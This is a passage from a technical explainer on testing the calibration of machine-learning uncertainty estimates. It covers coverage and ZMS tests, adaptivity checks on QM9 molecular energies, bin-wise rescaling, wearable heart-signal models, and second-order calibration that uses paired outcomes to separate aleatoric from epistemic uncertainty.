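The coincidence doesn't hold at other levels. With ν = 4, calibrated intervals of one standard deviation contain 77% of outcomes, compared with 68% for a bell curve. In all 33 materials datasets, the one-standard-deviation intervals contained too many outcomes.

At the 95% level, a dataset passes if the error margin around its coverage overlaps the range from 94.5% to 95.5%. Pernot considers the test usable up to a skewness of 0.85 for the squared z-scores, which allows a few more datasets than the limit for the ZMS:

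| Test on the 33 datasets | Pass | Fail | Untestable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZMS | 13 | 4 | 16 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 18 | 5 | 10 |

The two tests agreed on 13 of the 17 datasets where both could be applied. The five datasets that failed the coverage test had error bars that were somewhat too wide, with at most 97% of outcomes inside the intervals.

The coverage test is more reliable than the ZMS test but less sensitive. With 2,000 predictions and bell-curve errors, the coverage test has an even chance of failing a model whose standard deviations are all wrong by about 6%, while the ZMS test has an even chance at about 3%. Coverage also doesn't measure how far the misses fall outside the interval, so a model can pass even if its worst errors are very large.

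Coverage over the whole test set is an average, so random error bars can pass a coverage test after recalibration, as the section on object detectors showed. To check consistency, Pernot sorted the predictions in each of the 18 passing datasets into 20 bins by stated uncertainty and computed the coverage in each bin. Few bins failed. The worst dataset, on superconductors, had four failing bins, and its error bars were too small over a range of stated uncertainties.

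### Which scores conflict in a wider comparison

Other calibration scores can disagree, as the RCE and ZMS do. In the 2025 comparison described in the section on object detectors, Wibbeke and colleagues also ranked the real datasets by each score and found two groups of scores whose rankings disagreed.

- One group contains the NLL and other scores that judge the whole stated distribution against the outcome. Their rankings resemble those by RMSE and by the average width of the error bars.
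- The other group contains the quantile score and its relatives, which compare stated and observed frequencies. The ENCE belongs here but agrees less closely with the rest.

Some rankings were moderately reversed between the groups, and on one dataset the model scored best by the first group and worst by the second. Some conflict is expected, because accurate predictions also improve scores in the first group, and a model can be accurate with bad error bars.

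Besides the ENCE, which they recommend, Wibbeke and colleagues rate the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) highly. The CWC is the average width of the prediction intervals, relative to the range of outcomes, multiplied by a penalty if coverage falls below the stated level:

CWC = width · (1 + exp(−50 · (coverage − 0.95))) if coverage is below 0.95, and CWC = width otherwise.

The CWC detected the artificial miscalibration more consistently than any other score. But a calibrated model's coverage falls just below 95% in about half of all test sets, and the CWC then at least doubles. Making every error bar 10% too wide raises the width by only 10% and almost always avoids this penalty, so on average the model with the wrong error bars gets the better CWC. The comparison could not reveal this fault because none of its four distortions widened every error bar.

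The comparison included the NLL but not the RCE or ZMS. For a fixed set of uncertainties, the NLL is half the ZMS plus a constant. Making every standard deviation 10% too small barely changes the NLL, but it raises the ZMS from 1 to 1.23, which is easy to notice.

The artificial errors in the comparison also followed a bell curve. In the abstract of the journal version, Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2026) accordingly recommend the ENCE and CWC only within a "Gaussian uncertainty-based test framework". Pernot found that the z-scores clearly depart from a bell curve in seven or eight of the nine chemistry and materials datasets, so the recommendation may not hold for such data.

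## Molecular energies grouped by molecule instead of by uncertainty

The tests on the QM9 energies so far either pooled all the molecules or grouped them by stated uncertainty. Neither can show whether the error bars are right for a particular kind of molecule.

Suppose a model states the same standard deviation, √5 or about 2.24, for every molecule, but its RMSE is 1 for the lighter half and 3 for the heavier half. The overall mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, which equals the stated variance, so the model passes every test that pools the molecules or groups them by uncertainty, like the blood pressure model in the first section. But its error bars are 2.24 times too wide for light molecules and 25% too short for heavy ones. Pernot (2023) notes in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* that when the stated uncertainty is constant, average calibration guarantees consistency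 but not adaptivity.

Uncertainties that vary a little, for reasons unrelated to the errors, can hide almost as much miscalibration. In one of Pernot's simulations, the errors of 5,000 predictions grow with the size of the outcome, but the stated uncertainties only scatter by about 10% around a single value. In a reliability diagram with 15 bins, only the two extreme bins are noticeably off the diagonal, but grouping the same predictions by their input value shows strong miscalibration.

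### Testing groups of similar inputs

Pernot tests adaptivity with z-scores, as follows:

1. For each test prediction, keep the residual, the stated standard deviation and at least one feature of the input, such as the molecule's mass.
2. Compute the z-scores.
3. Sort the predictions by the feature and cut the list into groups.
4. In each group, compute the ZMS and its 95% bootstrap interval.
5. Count the groups whose interval contains 1. If the model is calibrated for all of them, this should be about 95% of the groups.
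6. Look for runs of neighbouring groups that are wrong in the same direction.

In the example above, the ZMS is 0.2 for the light molecules and 1.8 for the heavy ones. The inverse square root of the ZMS is the ratio of the error bars' width to the width they should have. The error bars are therefore 2.24 times as wide as they should be for the light molecules and 0.75 times as wide as they should be for the heavy ones.

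Step 5 needs many groups, and step 4 needs many predictions in each. Pernot therefore sets the number of groups to the square root of the number of predictions and recommends the count only for test sets of more than about 10,000 predictions.

The feature should not correlate strongly with the errors or the stated uncertainties. If it rises and falls with the uncertainty, the test only repeats the consistency check. When inputs such as images or molecular graphs have no obvious feature to sort by, one can group inputs that a dimension-reduction algorithm places close together, or sort by the predicted value. Sorting by the predicted value shows whether the error bars are reliable over the whole range of predictions, but it can also create false patterns. For example, if predictions scatter around the true values, the highest predictions are disproportionately overestimates.

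### Light molecules in QM9

For QM9, Pernot used each molecule's formula to calculate its mass and the fraction of its atoms that are heteroatoms (neither carbon nor hydrogen). These two features are almost uncorrelated with each other and only weakly correlated with the errors and uncertainties. The table gives the results for the 13,885 test molecules in 100 equal-size groups. The last column counts the groups whose average z-score is compatible with zero, which is a separate check for bias.

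| Grouped by | ZMS compatible with 1 | Average z-score compatible with 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated uncertainty | 86% | 97% |
| Molecular mass | 60% | 88% |
| Fraction of heteroatoms | 62% | 80% |

The 86% for stated uncertainty is only a minor failure. Bootstrap intervals from groups of about 139 molecules may contain the true value only 90% of the time, and with 100 groups the percentage varies by about 3 points by chance. These effects can't explain the results for mass and heteroatoms, which are far too low.

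Most of the failing mass groups are below 120 daltons. The ZMS there is around 0.5, so the error bars are about 1.4 times too wide. The error bars are slightly too narrow at 125 to 130 daltons, above the main cluster of masses. They are also too wide for molecules in which less than a tenth of the atoms are heteroatoms. The ZMS over the whole test set is 0.96, which does not reveal these errors. A chemist who rejected every prediction with an error bar above some limit would reject too many of the light molecules.

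### Scaling each bin separately

A single scaling factor can't correct error bars that are too long for some molecules and too short for others. Frenkel and Goldberger's method, proposed for medical images, sorts the predictions by stated uncertainty, divides them into bins and scales the uncertainties in each bin by the square root of that bin's ZMS.

Pernot (2023), in *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, tried this on QM9, with bins based on uncertainty, mass or both. Pernot started from the original uncertainties, before Busk and colleagues recalibrated them with isotonic regression. These error bars were about 1.8 times too wide. Pernot fitted the scaling factors on 10,000 molecules and applied them to the 13,885 test molecules. The paper prints the inverse of the scaling factor, which would widen the error bars further, so this is probably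 a misprint.

The number of bins is a compromise. One bin gives a single factor for all molecules. With as many bins as molecules, each error bar would equal that molecule's error, which doesn't help estimate the error for a new molecule. Frenkel and Goldberger used 15 bins, but matching isotonic regression on QM9 took 40 to 80 bins.

The table shows results on the test molecules. Each score is the average absolute value of the logarithm of the ZMS over 100 groups. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 0.3 means error bars are typically off by about 16%.

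| Recalibration | Grouped by uncertainty | Grouped by mass | Grouped by heteroatoms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 40 factors, by uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 80 factors, by mass | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 400 factors, by uncertainty and mass | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 23 factors, by oxygen and nitrogen content | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
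| Chance value | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Scaling by uncertainty did about as well as isotonic regression and left the same problem with mass. According to Pernot, the problem remains because each mass group contains a similar mix of uncertainties, so factors that depend only on the uncertainty change all mass groups by about the same amount.

Scaling by mass harmed consistency, raising that score from 0.19 under isotonic regression to 0.34. The mass score fell to 0.14 on the molecules used for fitting, but on the test molecules it was 0.40, worse than with isotonic regression. Each of the 80 factors came from only 125 molecules, so a few extreme errors may have distorted some of them.

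The 400 factors, from 20 uncertainty bins crossed with 20 mass bins, gave the best mass score on the test set. But they worsened consistency and average calibration, with the overall ZMS off by almost a fifth. Each factor was based on about 25 molecules. Using 1,000 per factor would take 400,000 molecules, three times as many as QM9 contains.

Pernot also chose the factors by minimizing these scores directly instead of the negative log-likelihood. This helped slightly on the fitting data and made little difference on the test data. Pernot concludes that simple adjustments after training are unlikely to achieve both consistency and adaptivity, and that changing the training itself is more promising. The evidence comes from one dataset with a few crude features, so a larger recalibration set or a better grouping might still work.

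### Ties from isotonic regression

Isotonic regression also makes consistency harder to measure, because its step function can give different predictions the same uncertainty. Wherever the squared errors fall as the stated variance rises, it sets the new variances to the average of those errors. For example, if predictions with stated variances of 1, 2 and 3 have squared errors of 4, 2 and 6, the new variances are 3, 3 and 6.

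The 13,885 test molecules in QM9 have only 138 different uncertainties, according to *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (Pernot, 2023). Of these values, 87 belong to a single molecule each, so the other 13,798 molecules share 51 values. The most common value covers about 1,500 molecules. With 50 equal-size bins of about 278 molecules, many bin edges separate molecules with the same uncertainty. The score then depends on the order of the tied molecules, as it does for tied answers on Humanity's Last Exam.

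Pernot tested the worst case on QM9 by sorting tied molecules by the size of their errors, so that the smaller errors in a tie went into earlier bins. The ENCE rose from 6.3% to 33% with 50 bins and from 5% to 13% with 15 bins. Random orders had much less effect. Over 250 of them, the 50-bin ENCE averaged 6.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.

Small changes can still reverse a test result. In its original order, QM9 fails the test that extrapolates the score to zero bins, whether the score is the ENCE or the ZVE. After random reordering, it passes about 8% of the time with the ENCE and about 34% of the time with the ZVE.

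Pernot suggests that researchers report how much their scores change under random reordering, or use centered isotonic regression, a variant that avoids the ties. Another option is to keep tied predictions together and merge any group of fewer than 100 with the smaller of its neighbours. This makes the result independent of the file order but leaves fewer groups. Mass and heteroatom fraction also have ties, with 398 and 76 distinct values. When Pernot repeated the adaptivity tests with 1,000 random orders and with the merging method, both features still failed.

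### Heart signals from a wearable sensor

Similar problems appear in models that read photoplethysmography (PPG) signals. A PPG sensor, such as the one in a smartwatch, shines light on the skin and measures how much is reflected, which changes with each heartbeat. Bench and colleagues compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty in models that estimate blood pressure or detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

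For blood pressure, they grouped predictions by stated uncertainty and measured local calibration with the ENCE. They used two test sets, one with new signals from patients in the training data and one with only new patients. The table shows the ENCE for systolic pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure readings) before and after isotonic regression, using the simpler of their two networks.

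| Method | Known patients, before | Known patients, after | New patients, before | New patients, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of five networks | 2.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Quantile regression | 11.6% | 2.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |

For known patients, recalibration greatly improved quantile regression, which predicts quantiles directly, but for new patients it made both methods worse. Bench and colleagues suggest that the recalibration and test data may have been too different. For new patients, the recalibration data came from only 45 people and the test data from 144 others. A correction fitted to one group of patients can be wrong for another, just as factors fitted to one set of molecules did not work for the next.

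They also plotted each error against its predicted uncertainty and concluded from the wide scatter that none of the methods was reliable at a small scale. But a calibrated model also produces a wide scatter. If its predicted standard deviation is 10 mmHg and the errors follow a bell curve, 38% of them are smaller than 5 mmHg and about 5% are larger than 20.

Bench and colleagues tested adaptivity for atrial fibrillation by computing the ECE separately for signals with and without the condition, and found much larger errors within each class than overall. With one method, isotonic regression lowered the overall ECE from 0.071 to 0.048, but raised it from 0.023 to 0.229 for signals without the condition and from 0.222 to 0.338 for signals with it. They concluded that the methods favour overall reliability and the more common class. Harris and colleagues repeat this finding in their good-practice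 guide and recommend checking each class separately.

A perfectly calibrated model fails this check, though, because the true class is an outcome and not a feature of the input. Suppose a model gives 100 signals a 70% probability of atrial fibrillation, and 70 of them have it. The top label is always "atrial fibrillation", with 70% confidence. That label is right for all 70 signals with the condition, so their ECE is 0.3, and wrong for the other 30, so their ECE is 0.7. The per-class scores therefore can't show that the probabilities are wrong for any recognizable group of patients. They also rest on few people, since the 9,580 test signals without the condition came from just five.

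Grouping by signal quality properly tests adaptivity because the quality is known before the outcome. Harris and colleagues recommend this grouping for numerical predictions. Bench and colleagues mention it as a possibility but grouped their blood pressure results only by stated uncertainty. Skin tone would be another sensible choice, since blood-oxygen readings from PPG sensors were inaccurate for patients with dark skin during the Covid pandemic.

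### How far the grouping can go

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) adds a group variable to the usual calibration condition, so that outcomes must match the stated distribution among all inputs with the same prediction and the same group. This gives a range of tests, from the ordinary condition when the variable is empty to individual calibration when it is the input itself.

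This condition is stricter than testing by uncertainty and by a feature separately. Suppose a model has equal numbers of light and heavy molecules, each split evenly between small and large stated uncertainties:

| | Small uncertainty | Large uncertainty | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light molecules | ZMS 0.5 | ZMS 1.5 | 1 |
| Heavy molecules | ZMS 1.5 | ZMS 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

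The model passes when we group by mass and when we group by uncertainty, but it is wrong in all four cells.

Testing every combination of features quickly makes the groups too small. Seven yes-or-no features define 128 groups, which leaves an average of about 108 of the 13,885 QM9 molecules in each, barely above the minimum of 100. If the errors have heavy tails and each group needs 1,000 molecules, at most three features can be combined. Testing many features one at a time needs less data, but some tests will fail by chance.

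Adversarial group calibration avoids the choice of features by drawing many random subsets of the test set and reporting the worst calibration error among them. Pernot decided against using it as a test of adaptivity, partly because a random subset seldom isolates a local problem. A random group of QM9 molecules contains light and heavy ones in roughly the same proportions as the whole test set, so its ZMS tends to be close to the overall value. When a random group does fail, it is also hard to tell what its members have in common.

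Harris and colleagues consider individual reliability the most relevant kind for a doctor who has a single measurement from a patient, and note that robust measures of it are lacking. The proof by Zhao and colleagues in the first section implies that no test on single outcomes can fill this gap without further assumptions. Even if we assume that the errors follow a bell curve centered on the prediction, a single residual of 1 is compatible with any standard deviation from about 0.45 to 32, at the 95% level. With 100 residuals and an RMSE of 1, the range narrows to 0.88 to 1.16, but it then describes the group as a whole.

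It is unclear what individual calibration would mean for QM9. Each energy comes from a fixed calculation, so repeating it for the same molecule should give the same value. The model's error on that molecule is therefore one fixed number, and a standard deviation can only describe how errors vary across a group of molecules.

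## Two outcomes per input: checking uncertainty about the probability itself

Some models report two numbers for a yes-or-no event: a probability, and a measure of how far that probability may be from the true one. The second number often comes from an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The average of their predictions is the probability, and the variance is the second number. Testing the second number requires at least two outcomes for the same input.

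### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains in the outcome even when its true probability is known. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the true probability, and more data or a better model could reduce that doubt. According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), the distinction comes from risk analysis and reliability engineering, and a 2014 paper brought it to machine learning.

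*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. If the model predicts a 50% probability, the scan may be ambiguous, so that no model could do better from the image alone. Or the scan may be clear, but the model can't tell which of two diagnoses is right. A better model would help only in the second case.

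### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a large group of inputs, and we have measured nothing that distinguishes them. In world A, every one of these inputs has a true probability of 0.5. In world B, half have a true probability of 0.1 and half have 0.9.

With one outcome per input, the two worlds produce data with the same distribution, like the two explanations of the patients' survival in the first section. The model is calibrated in both, and collecting more inputs doesn't help tell them apart.

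Now suppose we observe two independent outcomes for each input.

| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event happens both times | 25% | 41% |
| Event happens neither time | 25% | 41% |
| Event happens once | 50% | 18% |
| The two outcomes agree | 50% | 82% |

The 41% is the average of 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.9² = 0.81. Twenty pairs are enough to tell these worlds apart fairly reliably. If we conclude that we are in world B whenever the two outcomes match in at least 14 pairs, we are wrong about 6% of the time in world A and 5% in world B.

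The pairs also measure how much the true probabilities vary. Let p be the true probability of a randomly chosen input from the group, and Y₁ and Y₂ its two outcomes. Both outcomes are 1 with probability p², so E[Y₁Y₂] = E[p²]. Subtracting the product of the averages gives

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[p²] − (E[p])² = Var(p).

The covariance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in world A and 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 in world B. In world B every true probability is 0.4 away from 0.5, and 0.4² is 0.16.

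The variance of a single outcome, which is 0.25 in both worlds, then splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p),

where m is the average of p. The first part is aleatoric and the second epistemic. World A has 0.25 + 0, and world B has 0.09 + 0.16.

The rankECE score also multiplies two residuals, but they come from different inputs with neighbouring predictions. Its average would be zero in both worlds, because two different inputs from the group have unrelated true probabilities. Telling the worlds apart requires two outcomes for the same input.

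Small variation is much harder to detect. If the true probabilities in world B were 0.4 and 0.6, the outcomes would agree 52% of the time instead of 50%, and we would need about 6,400 pairs for the same reliability.

The argument also depends on the two outcomes being independent for a given input. Suppose the outcomes are two doctors' opinions, and in world A, half the time the second doctor copies the first. The opinions then agree 75% of the time and have a covariance of 0.125, which looks like strong epistemic uncertainty even though there is none.

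### Training a model on pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use pairs to train models that report both numbers correctly. They call a model second-order calibrated if, among all inputs that it treats alike, the true probabilities have the stated average and the stated variance:

E[p(X) | group] = m and Var(p(X) | group) = v.

For our group of inputs, the correct report has m = 0.5 in both worlds, with v = 0 in world A and v = 0.16 in world B. With more than two classes, the model reports a full covariance matrix for the class probabilities.

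This is provably equivalent to ordinary calibration for pairs of outcomes. If a model's predicted joint probabilities for both outcomes are calibrated, the m and v derived from them are second-order calibrated, and the reverse also holds. Ordinary training methods therefore work once each outcome is replaced by a pair.

To get v from such a model, we compare its probability for an outcome before and after it sees the other outcome of the pair. Johnson and colleagues call this second look "cheating", by analogy with a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer. Someone who already knows the true probability gains nothing from peeking. The stated variance for outcome y is

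v(y) = P(Y₁ = y) · [P(Y₂ = y | Y₁ = y) − P(Y₁ = y)].

In world B, learning that the event happened once raises the probability that it happens again from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, so v = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. In world A, the probability stays at 0.5, so v = 0.

For a calibrated pair model, the true probability is also less than √(v/0.05) away from the stated one for at least 95% of inputs with variance v. This limit is 0.045 when v is 0.0001. When v is 0.16, it is 1.8, which excludes nothing because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. For a stated probability of 0.5, the limit excludes something only when v is below 0.0125.

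**Ambiguous photographs.** The first experiment used CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The models had to predict the share of people choosing each label. Johnson and colleagues pretrained all models on a version of the CIFAR-10 training set with three labels per image. They then used half of the CIFAR-10H images for further training and validation, and the other half for evaluation. The pair models learned to predict two randomly chosen labels jointly, while the other methods got the same two labels as separate examples.

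The second-order calibration error (ECE-2) is the average gap, over 100 equal-size bins, between the predicted variance and the squared distance from the predicted probability to the true one. The values in the table are sums over the ten classes. For the harder version of the task, the researchers added classes, which made the labels more random, and scrambled the middle of each image.

| Method | Stated variance | Actual squared error | ECE-2 | Stated, harder task | Actual, harder task | ECE-2, harder task |
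| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.387 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.112 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.134 | 0.154 | 0.022 |
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.011 |

Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a distribution over possible probabilities. SNGP is a network whose output layer approximates a Gaussian process.

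The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder task, but its stated variance did not change. Its ordinary calibration error was 0.03 on both tasks, so the usual check would not have revealed the problem. On the first task, the ensemble's ECE-2 equals its average actual error minus its average stated variance (0.053 − 0.014), which happens only if the stated variance is too small in practically every bin.

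The "true" probabilities are the shares of about 50 people who chose each label, which adds a little noise to the actual error. For an image on which people split evenly between two labels, this adds about 0.01, which is too small to explain the gaps for the first three methods. The pair models sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage this.

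**Digits of π.** In their second experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about digits of π, such as whether a digit is even or how it is spelled. Early digits appeared more often in training than later ones. For each statement the model generated, they computed a confidence by dividing the statement's probability before the model saw any answer by its probability after the model saw the same statement as the first answer. If the pair model is calibrated, the share of false statements is at most 1 minus the average confidence.

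The model had not learned digit 2,506. For example, the statement that this digit is even got a confidence of 0.53, and the statement that it is spelled "three" got 0.073. These are close to the right values for a guess, since five of the ten digits are even and one is three.

In a test on 3,000 digits with 120 statements each, the share of false statements was generally slightly below the limit. Filtering statements by this confidence left a similar or smaller share of false ones than other common filters did. But some confidences were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few were around 10,000. The model is therefore only approximately calibrated over pairs of whole sentences, even on this simple task.

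**Crossing a frozen lake.** In the third experiment, a model learned to imitate experts who cross a grid with a lake, part of which is unsafe. The experts always know which part is unsafe, but the model gets this information only half the time. Each training pair contains two expert routes that avoid the same unsafe part. When the model lacks this information, it gives a route a much higher probability for the second expert if the first expert took it, so routes across the lake get low confidence. After the researchers rejected these routes, only routes around the lake remained.

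### Checking and repairing a stated variance

We can also use pairs to check a model trained in the ordinary way. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) define an error with two parts, both computed over inputs with the same predicted m and v. The first is the difference between the average of Y₁ and m, and the second is the difference between the average of Y₁Y₂ and m² + v. If a model predicts m = 0.5 and v = 0 in world B, the first part is zero and the second is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16.

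Estimating this error still requires grouping similar predictions, and the impossibility results from the section on cancelling errors apply here too. Ciosek and colleagues avoid them by adding a little random noise to the model's two outputs, so that the averages change smoothly from one prediction to the next. The estimation error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. The guarantee covers only the model with noise added, so people would have to use that version.

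The fitted averages can also correct the predictions, by replacing m and v with values estimated from the pairs. Ciosek and colleagues tried this on a simulated ensemble of 20 networks, all trained on the same 24 examples. The correlation between the ensemble's predicted variance and the true variance rose from 0.10 to 0.74 after a correction fitted on 20,000 pairs. The two-part error fell from 0.37 to 0.04, though some of that drop comes from correcting the probability m, which doesn't need pairs.

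They also tested the repair on real labels, from a dataset in which 20 people judged the sentiment of each of 300 texts about the weather. The task was to find texts on which two new people would disagree. Out of every 100 texts selected, the repair with pairs found 46.4 disagreements, compared with 30.9 for a similar repair without pairs and 49.8 with perfect knowledge. However, the researchers constructed the model's scores so that methods using only one of the two numbers could not succeed. The test therefore shows that the second number can matter, but not how often it does in practice.

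Two outcomes per input determine the variance of the true probabilities but not their whole distribution. Suppose that in a world C, 32% of inputs have a true probability of 0, 36% have 0.5 and 32% have 1. The average is 0.5 and the variance 0.16, as in world B, so pairs of outcomes have the same distribution in both worlds. Three outcomes per input don't distinguish the worlds either, but four do, because all four agree for 66% of inputs in world B and 69% in world C. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that k outcomes per input give good estimates of the first k moments, such as the average and the average square. Two outcomes per input are therefore enough to split the variance of an outcome into its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

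### Where second outcomes come from

The easiest source of repeated outcomes for one input is human judgment, because several people can label the same image or text. Valdenegro-Toro notes that noise can have a reference value only with special setups like this, such as crowdsourced labels or repeated measurements. Another source is a large model that a smaller one is trained to imitate, since we can sample as many answers from it as we like.

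Many dataset makers collected several labels per input but published only the majority vote. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, found that accounting for label confidence significantly changed the ranking of models on medical imaging benchmarks. They urge researchers to release the raw annotations.

However, repeated labels measure a different quantity from repeated events. If we ask ten doctors whether a scan shows a fracture, we estimate the probability that a doctor says yes, but all ten may be wrong for the same reason. A model that is second-order calibrated on these labels gives reliable variances for doctors' opinions, but perhaps not for fractures.

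Some events happen only once, so we can't observe a second outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues give patients' health outcomes as their example, and the same is true of tomorrow's weather. Asking a language model the same question many times doesn't help us check whether its stated chance of being right is correct, because we get many predictions but the reference answer stays the same.

### Repeated measurements of a number

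The same idea works for numerical predictions, where a mean squared residual combines the noise with the prediction's own error. With two independent measurements Y₁ and Y₂ of the same input, a prediction μ and a true mean m, we get

½ · E[(Y₁ − Y₂)²] = noise variance,

E[(Y₁ − μ)(Y₂ − μ)] = (m − μ)².

The prediction drops out of the difference, so only noise remains. In the product, the noise averages out and only the prediction's error remains. Here are the two temperature examples from the first section again:

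| | Noise of 2 °C, prediction off by 1 °C | Noise of 1 °C, prediction off by 2 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared residual | 5 | 5 |
| Half the mean squared difference | 4 | 1 |
| Mean product of residuals | 1 | 4 |

The split is exact even for a single pair. If the prediction is 20 °C and two thermometers read 23 °C and 21 °C, the residuals are 3 and 1. Half the squared difference between the readings is 2 and the product of the residuals is 3, which add up to the average squared residual, (9 + 1)/2 = 5.

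If a model predicts separate variances for noise and for its own error, we can check each with the usual bins. We bin by the predicted noise variance and compare it with half the mean squared difference in each bin, then bin by the predicted error variance and compare it with the mean product. Johnson and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Lahlou and colleagues that trains a model to predict (y₁ − y₂)² directly and uses the result to work out the epistemic part.

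The noise is much easier to measure than the prediction's error. If the noise follows a bell curve, 200 pairs are enough to estimate its variance to within about 10%. In the first temperature example, estimating the prediction's squared error to within 10% would take about 2,400 pairs.

This method counts errors that both measurements share as errors of the model. If both thermometers read 1 °C too high, the extra degree cancels in the difference between the readings but remains in the product. The QM9 energies have no noise, so all of a model's error on them is epistemic.

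### Tests that use one outcome per input

Researchers without repeated outcomes often evaluate epistemic uncertainty by how well it works on a substitute task, such as detecting inputs unlike the training data or choosing which inputs to label next. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on image datasets with repeated human labels, which also let them measure the actual excess error. Some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. This is partly because the tasks need different scores. For example, the ideal score for detecting unusual inputs depends only on how common the inputs are, not on their outcomes.

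**A test for sets of models.** In *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) treat the predictions of an ensemble's members as spanning a range of possible probabilities. Ideally, the true probabilities for every input lie within that range. One outcome per input can't show this, so they test the weaker condition that some weighted average of the members' predictions is calibrated, where the weights may differ from input to input.

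On separate data, they train a neural network to choose the weights for each input so that the combined prediction is accurate and has a low calibration error. They then compute the combined prediction's calibration error on the test set and reject the ensemble if that error is above 95% of the simulated chance values.

The test assumes that the network finds weights close to the best ones. If it doesn't, the test can reject a good ensemble too often, as it did in some simulations. The result also depends on the measure of calibration error. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, two measures led to opposite conclusions for four of six ensembles. In all 24 tests on real images, averaging the members led to the same conclusion as using the learned weights.

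A rejection is evidence that the ensemble's range misses the true probability for some inputs. For example, if every member predicts between 0.6 and 0.8 and the event happens half the time, no weighted average of the members can be calibrated. But a pass doesn't show that the range contains the true probability. In world B, an ensemble whose members all predict 0.5 passes, though its range never contains the true probability. Jürgens and colleagues point out that their condition is necessary but not sufficient, and give a similar example in which a constant prediction of 0.5 and a perfect classifier are both calibrated.

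**Epistemic calibration error.** Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a check on the stated variance itself. Take all inputs for which the members of an ensemble give the same list of predictions φ, with mean m and variance v, and let q be the frequency of the event among them. The model is epistemically calibrated if the average squared distance between the members' predictions and q equals the stated variance:

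E[(q − φ)²] = v.

This looks like a test of v. But expanding the square, as Hoarau does in the proof, gives

E[(q − φ)²] = (q − m)² + v.

The stated variance appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the condition q = m, so any variance passes if the mean is right. In our example, an ensemble with half its members predicting 0.1 and half predicting 0.9 has m = 0.5 and v = 0.16, and it passes in both worlds. An ensemble whose members all predict 0.5 also passes in both.

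| Model states | True world | Set test | Epistemic calibration | Check with pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, variance 0 | A | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.5, variance 0 | B | pass | pass | fail |
| 0.5, variance 0.16 | A | pass | pass | fail |
| 0.5, variance 0.16 | B | pass | pass | pass |

The condition is still stricter than ordinary calibration because it groups inputs by the whole list of predictions. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction is 0.7 for two equally large groups of inputs, one where its members agree and one where they disagree. If the event happens 60% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second, the ordinary check passes because the overall rate is 70%, but Hoarau's fails because it tests the groups separately.

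To estimate the error, Hoarau sorts the lists of predictions into bins. The estimate provably converges to the right value if the frequency changes smoothly and the data, the ensemble and the number of bins all grow without limit. With finite bins, the cancellation is no longer exact. Suppose a forest has two trees and two inputs share a bin. One tree predicts 0.2 and 0.8 for the inputs, and the other predicts 0.8 and 0.2. The variance is 0.09 for each input, but both trees average 0.5 over the bin, so the variance of the averages is zero. If the event happens half the time, the score is 0.09 even though the model's mean is right.

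This may explain why random forests did badly in Hoarau's experiments. On CIFAR-10, their epistemic calibration error was 0.03 to 0.04, which would mean typical gaps of 17 to 20 percentage points if binning had no effect, yet their ordinary ECE was only 1 to 4 points. With 100 trees and 100 bins, each bin probably mixed quite different lists of predictions.

**Splitting the group by a feature.** One outcome per input is sometimes enough to show that the true probabilities vary. Suppose a feature splits the group with a predicted probability of 0.5 into two halves, and the event happens 20% of the time in one half and 80% in the other. Apart from sampling error, the true probabilities then have a variance of at least 0.3² = 0.09, so a model that predicts a variance of 0 is wrong. If no feature splits the group, we still don't know whether we are in world A or world B. Johnson and colleagues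 note that a lower bound on this kind of error can be estimated, but an upper bound is difficult to get.
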